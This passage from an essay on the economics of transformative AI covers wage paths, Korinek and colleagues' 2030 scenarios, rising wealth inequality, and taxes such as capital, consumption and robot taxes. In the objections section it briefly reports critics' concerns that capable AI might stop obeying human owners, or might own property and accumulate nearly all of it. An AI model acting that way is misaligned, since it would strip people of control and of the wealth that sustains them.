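They also question whether compute and labor would be the only scarce inputs, since rare earth minerals could limit growth too. Restrepo accepts that a zone without AI would have to compete for land and other scarce resources, which invalidates his argument, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Another objection, a political one, is that workers might not receive even what their work was worth if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming power.

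How wages change on the way to full automation depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, though some groups' wages fall for a time. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly, and people whose last remaining task becomes automatable always earn less. Korinek and Suh's scenarios resemble this second path, because their firms can automate a task as soon as it is technically possible.

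Thompson and colleagues expect compute to be a serious constraint. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They cite an estimate that even if the cost of computer vision halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks it can already do. But the chips that run AI have improved for longer than ordinary processors, and Trammell and Korinek report that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Limits on compute are a stronger reason to expect a slow transition in some jobs than to doubt predictions about where wages will end up.

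### The years to 2030

Korinek and colleagues model the short run in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but they assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, which has ties to a company that sells AI, published the paper in September 2026.

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up about 62 percent of workers, and everyone else. AI affects only tasks in cognitive occupations. It either helps a worker do a task faster or does the task alone, in which case the income from that task goes to capital. Displaced workers are slow to find jobs in the other group, and cognitive wages also adjust slowly, so some of these workers become unemployed.

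In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity in the tasks it affects, does 90 percent of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. The results for the start of 2030 are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, relative to a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
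| Average wage, relative to a path without AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The average wage in the extreme scenario overstates how well workers are doing because it covers only people with jobs. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, and total labor income is just 0.5 percent higher than without AI. The fall in cognitive wages depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

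Whether the average wage rises at all depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by one percent:

| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3 (used in the main results) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| infinite | +5.6% | +30.1% |

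AI increases the demand for data centers and other capital. If investors cannot supply much more capital, its rental price rises, and each 1% increase lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent. Wages are most likely to fall when AI takes over many tasks but does them only slightly more cheaply than people, because the savings are then too small to offset the income that shifts to capital.

Korinek and colleagues relate this to a result by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning (2019) that technical change cannot lower the average wage if capital is available in any amount at an unchanged interest rate. Workers and capital owners together receive all the gains from higher productivity, so if owners earn the same return on capital as before, the gains go to workers.

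Wages collapse in the long-run models because this condition fails. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the yearly return on capital before depreciation rises from about 16 percent to 50 percent. Better robots lower wages by raising the return that workers' equipment has to match. Where land is scarce, landowners can take the gains even if interest rates stay the same. In standard growth models, the return on capital falls back as people save more, but it need not fall if machines can keep producing more machines without running short of labor.

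Korinek and colleagues' choice of 3 for the elasticity in 2030 is a judgment. It is half of an existing long-run estimate, but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They lean toward a high value because world markets finance computing capacity and companies can build it in a year or two. If financing were harder to find or construction slower, the same advances in AI could lower the average wage.

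The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and any fall in consumer demand when people lose their jobs. Displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the full wage there, although in reality people who change occupation often take a pay cut. The most important omission is robotics. Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario because AI makes the economy richer while leaving physical work to people. If robots also improved quickly, those workers would face the same competition, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues give this as the main reason they stop at 2030.

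## How income would divide among people, and what policy could do

A falling labor share would widen inequality because capital income is far more concentrated than wages. Suppose the poorer half of households receives 20 percent of all wages and 1 percent of all capital income. With a labor share of 60 percent, that half gets 12.4 percent of total income. If the labor share fell to 10 percent, it would get 2.9 percent, and total output would have to grow more than fourfold to keep its income from falling.

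Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, attribute the difference to the fact that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They expect ownership of AI to be more concentrated than ownership of other capital, because few companies can afford to train the leading models.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, the December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that wealth in the United States is distributed more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans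 have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100 percent would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient to rise above 0.75, because people hold different assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help produce chips or robots. Land also makes up little of its price; the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The gains would go mainly to people who own companies, especially AI startups.

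### Why the gap could keep growing

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labor were complements. When the rich accumulated capital, returns on it fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality, since machines would stay useful without more workers to run them.

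If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, inequality would settle at a very high level. Any lasting difference in saving or returns would make inequality grow. Suppose one family earns 10 percent a year and reinvests four fifths of it, while another earns 8 percent and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8 percent a year and the second by 4 percent. If the first family starts ten times as rich as the second, it is 66 times as rich after 50 years.

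If some people persistently save more than others, for any reason, they will eventually be the rich. The argument therefore does not depend on the rich continuing to save more, as they have tended to do in the past.

Returns differ partly because large investors can buy into private companies while those companies are growing fastest. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote their essay. They attribute the rise to secret technology becoming more important to companies. Small investors cannot judge what a secret is worth, so they offer less for the shares than large investors who can investigate. In a very unequal world, companies would also have less reason to go public, because small investors would have little money to invest.

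Trammell later sounded less worried about this when speaking to Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Excluding tiny firms, private companies still make up well under 20 percent of the value of American companies, and he guessed that small investors' access would keep improving over the long run. Differences in saving therefore look like a more reliable cause of divergence.

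Wealth would also move between families less than it does today. New entrepreneurs now overtake people who inherited their wealth, but if AI systems founded the companies, the gains would go to whoever owned those systems. Heirs who squander a fortune can now work for a living, and their children can build new wealth from wages. Without wages, a family that had spent its capital could hardly ever recover.

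### Poor countries

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorest countries have plenty of workers, who become much more productive when firms import modern equipment and techniques. Trammell and Patel credit Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2021) with observing that this catch-up growth ends once capital can easily replace labor. From then on, a country's relative income would depend mostly on how much capital it started with.

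Natural resources would rescue only a few countries, because they account for a small share of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Trammell advises poor countries to buy a broad index of the world's companies soon, either through a state fund or by subsidizing citizens' purchases. If automation made returns very high, small savings would fund a lot of consumption. He would still train workers, in case AI advances slowly. Imas pointed out to Patel that an index works well if AI resembles electricity, which enriched the companies that used it more than the utilities that sold it. It works badly if a few AI developers keep most of the gains and ordinary investors can't buy shares in them.

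### Objections to the premises

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to the essay, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have every service, so it may not matter who owns the robots. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would also happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now. He reports Patel's answer that inequality is itself the problem.

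Mowshowitz is more worried that great wealth turns into political power, a concern Trammell and Patel share. He also notes that even amid abundance, people with no capital and no labor they can sell would depend on transfers or charity. In such a rich world, though, a very small tax could support them in comfort.

Thompson also expects new kinds of human work. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1 percent did, and the rest had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. This precedent is weak evidence about transformative AI, because farmhands moved into factory and office work that machines could not yet do. His better argument is that people want human art, company and partners, though it is uncertain, as described earlier, how much of their income they would spend on them. Trammell and Patel have since clarified that "full automation" means only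 that production no longer needs people. Some people might still work, even for high wages.

Both critics doubt that today's property rights would survive. Stratechery calls it odd to imagine that such a capable AI would still obey human owners and the property law of 2025. Zvi says the essay's conclusion follows from its premises by "basic math", but that the essay also assumes, without saying so, that people stay in control, that they remain the main owners of capital, and that the law protects property on any scale. He argues that if AI systems could own property, the ones told to maximize returns would end up with almost all of it. Growiec and colleagues observe that a country's people lose just as much if autonomous AI systems take the gains as if foreigners do.

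Trammell and Patel offer their policy proposals on the condition that democracy lasts. They think ordinary people could keep some power even when their labor is no longer needed for production, because enough people would still be able to do serious damage. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who replied that people's share of the capacity for violence would also shrink toward zero. Trammell and Patel's essay is therefore more convincing about how wealth would divide among people who had kept control of AI than about whether they would keep it.

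### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel mainly propose what Piketty proposed, a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. They concede that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because growth would come mainly from accumulating machines, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality. The traditional objection that heavy taxes discourage hard work would be much weaker, since the economy would no longer depend on rewarding people for it.

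The tax would have to be global because investors can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At a return of 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Automated factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. Tax havens are small today because few people live in them, so larger countries can threaten them with sanctions, but a haven with enough robots might outgrow those countries.

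A milder version of the problem has already come up in California, where a proposed 2026 tax on billionaires would cover gains on unsold shares, including hard-to-sell stakes in startups. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it. Zvi predicted it would drive the technology industry out of San Francisco, although he thinks a global wealth tax could work if the major powers wanted it.

Albrecht argues that even a perfectly coordinated capital tax could hurt workers. Investors who cannot move their money can still save less. If they require the same return after tax, the capital stock shrinks until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

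The earlier example in which accumulation stops shows how large this effect can be. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, capital settled at nine times its starting level, where it earned 3 percent after depreciation, and workers received a third of income. If that return is taxed at 50 percent, capital must earn 6 percent before tax for owners to keep 3 percent. In the long run, the capital stock falls by 78 percent and the wage by 35 percent. Giving workers all the tax revenue would replace less than half of what they lost.

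Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht is answering a different question, because the tax is meant to reduce inequality after machines have replaced workers. Who is right depends on timing. While wages are still a large part of income, a heavy capital tax could leave workers poorer. Once wages are close to zero, workers have little wage income left to lose, and the tax's main drawback is slower growth. Owners also bear more of the tax in the first years, because the machines they have already built remain.

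Trammell and Patel single out large inheritances as a better target for taxation. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving. Mowshowitz doubts that such a tax would raise much if the very rich stopped dying.

### Which taxes would still raise money

Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that such a tax can raise:

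maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when the labor share is 20 percent. All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP, and no tax on wages could raise that much if the labor share were below about 29 percent.

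They set out which taxes could take over:

| Economy | Taxes on wages | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | main role | supporting role | supporting role |
| Little paid work, but people still consume most output | no role | main role | supporting role |
| AI systems use most output for their own purposes | no role | no role | main role |

Consumption taxes come first because they do not penalize saving. If investments earn 10 percent, a person who postpones a purchase for a year can buy 10 percent more, whether the tax on consumption is zero or 50 percent. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that gain to 5 percent. A consumption tax also reaches existing wealth when its owners spend it. Replacing all existing US taxes would require a consumption tax rate of about 37.5 percent. Evasion and untaxed work at home limit how high the rate can go,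 and Korinek and Lockwood see a case for taxing capital income too once the rate reaches that limit.

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would be more efficient than a capital tax. But they object that it would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, as concentrated as before. The rich might also put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. The choice between the two taxes depends on whether the aim is to equalize living standards or ownership.

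By the same reasoning, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when households buy them but not when businesses use them. They would mostly save taxes on robots and computing hardware for the last stage in the table, because these taxes discourage investment. At that stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, would reinvest nearly all their income, and a consumption tax would not reach what they reinvest. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax a share of the AI's capital each year and leave the rest to grow. In their simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and the capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent.

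At every stage they favor taxing rents, meaning returns above what it takes to get someone to invest. Land and monopoly profits are the usual examples. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. Taxes on land and other natural resources also cannot raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5 percent of income.

### Steering technology toward workers

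Governments could try to influence which machines companies invent instead of redistributing income afterwards. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) propose taxing technologies that replace workers to encourage inventors to develop ones that make workers more productive. They find such a tax worthwhile when redistribution is costly, even though it sacrifices some output.

A tax's effect on automation depends on what is taxed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much and finds that a proportional tax on profits does not change their decisions. Suppose automating raises a firm's profit from $10 million to $12 million. After a 25 percent tax, the firm keeps $9 million if it automates and $7.5 million if it doesn't, so it still automates. A $3 million tax on the robots instead would stop it, because automating would then leave it with $9 million rather than $10 million. A basic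 income would not change the decision either.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) describes a case in which the best policy is to tax AI capital and subsidize traditional capital and manual work. This conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax AI hardware in the early stages, so the case for a robot tax depends on how well governments can redistribute by other means.

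Steering would probably work only for a while. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves find that it stops working once labor has lost most of its value. After that, they would steer inventors toward making consumer goods cheaper. Even before then, rising wages would make it more and more profitable to replace workers. Trammell and Patel call the idea of preserving democracy through steering "hopeless".

### Basic income or shares for everyone

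A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum. Universal basic capital gives everyone an ownership stake, such as shares in AI companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that either could bring a lasting reduction in inequality if the money comes from capital. They would finance a basic income from capital taxes and let it rise with capital income, since a fixed payment would fall further and further behind.

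Imas prefers shares for political reasons. He told Patel that people who live on a government check depend on whoever wins the next election, whereas shareholders have property rights. But shares would not help someone who loses a job within six months, and the government might pick the wrong companies. Trammell recommends deciding separately how to raise the money and how to hand it out. For example, a government could tax consumption broadly and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone, without seizing any particular company.

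Korinek and Lockwood value public stakes in AI companies as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but wages hold up. If AI replaces most workers, the shares pay off just as revenue from wage taxes collapses. The insurance works only if governments or citizens buy the shares before prices reflect the expected gains. People could also sell their shares and spend the money, leaving themselves and their heirs with nothing to live on, so Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on spending might become necessary.

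### Compensating workers before 2030

Compensating workers for lost pay looks manageable if AI makes the economy much richer. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations in 2030 is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would cover the whole loss. After the transfer, everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI.

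Maintaining workers' incomes would be harder if AI raised productivity less. Korinek and colleagues also consider a case in which AI replaces many workers but saves little on each task, and investors are slow to supply more capital. GDP rises by only 7.2 percent, and holding cognitive workers' income steady would take 84 percent of that gain. Trammell thinks this outcome is possible but unlikely, because technology good enough to replace so many workers would probably make the economy grow quickly.

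Governments might not make transfers even if they could afford them. Korinek and colleagues point out that American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated. Patel adds that voters who earn far less might not support sending $200,000 a year to a laid-off software engineer.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, look for taxes that would leave every group of workers better off. In their model, wages rise faster than GDP for people who build AI and fall for people it replaces. Taxing the builders can fund compensation for the replaced workers. The tax rate needed just to keep the replaced workers' consumption at its old level first rises and later falls, because the builders' growing incomes make the same compensation easier to fund. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising.

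AI companies have also suggested taxes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments raise more of their revenue from capital, through higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on lasting profits from AI. Jackson and Kanik find that early in the transition, a tax on AI profits would not be enough to compensate the workers AI replaces, even if a single company controlled the technology. That company's profits would grow more slowly than those workers' losses, so the government would also have to tax the workers who gain.
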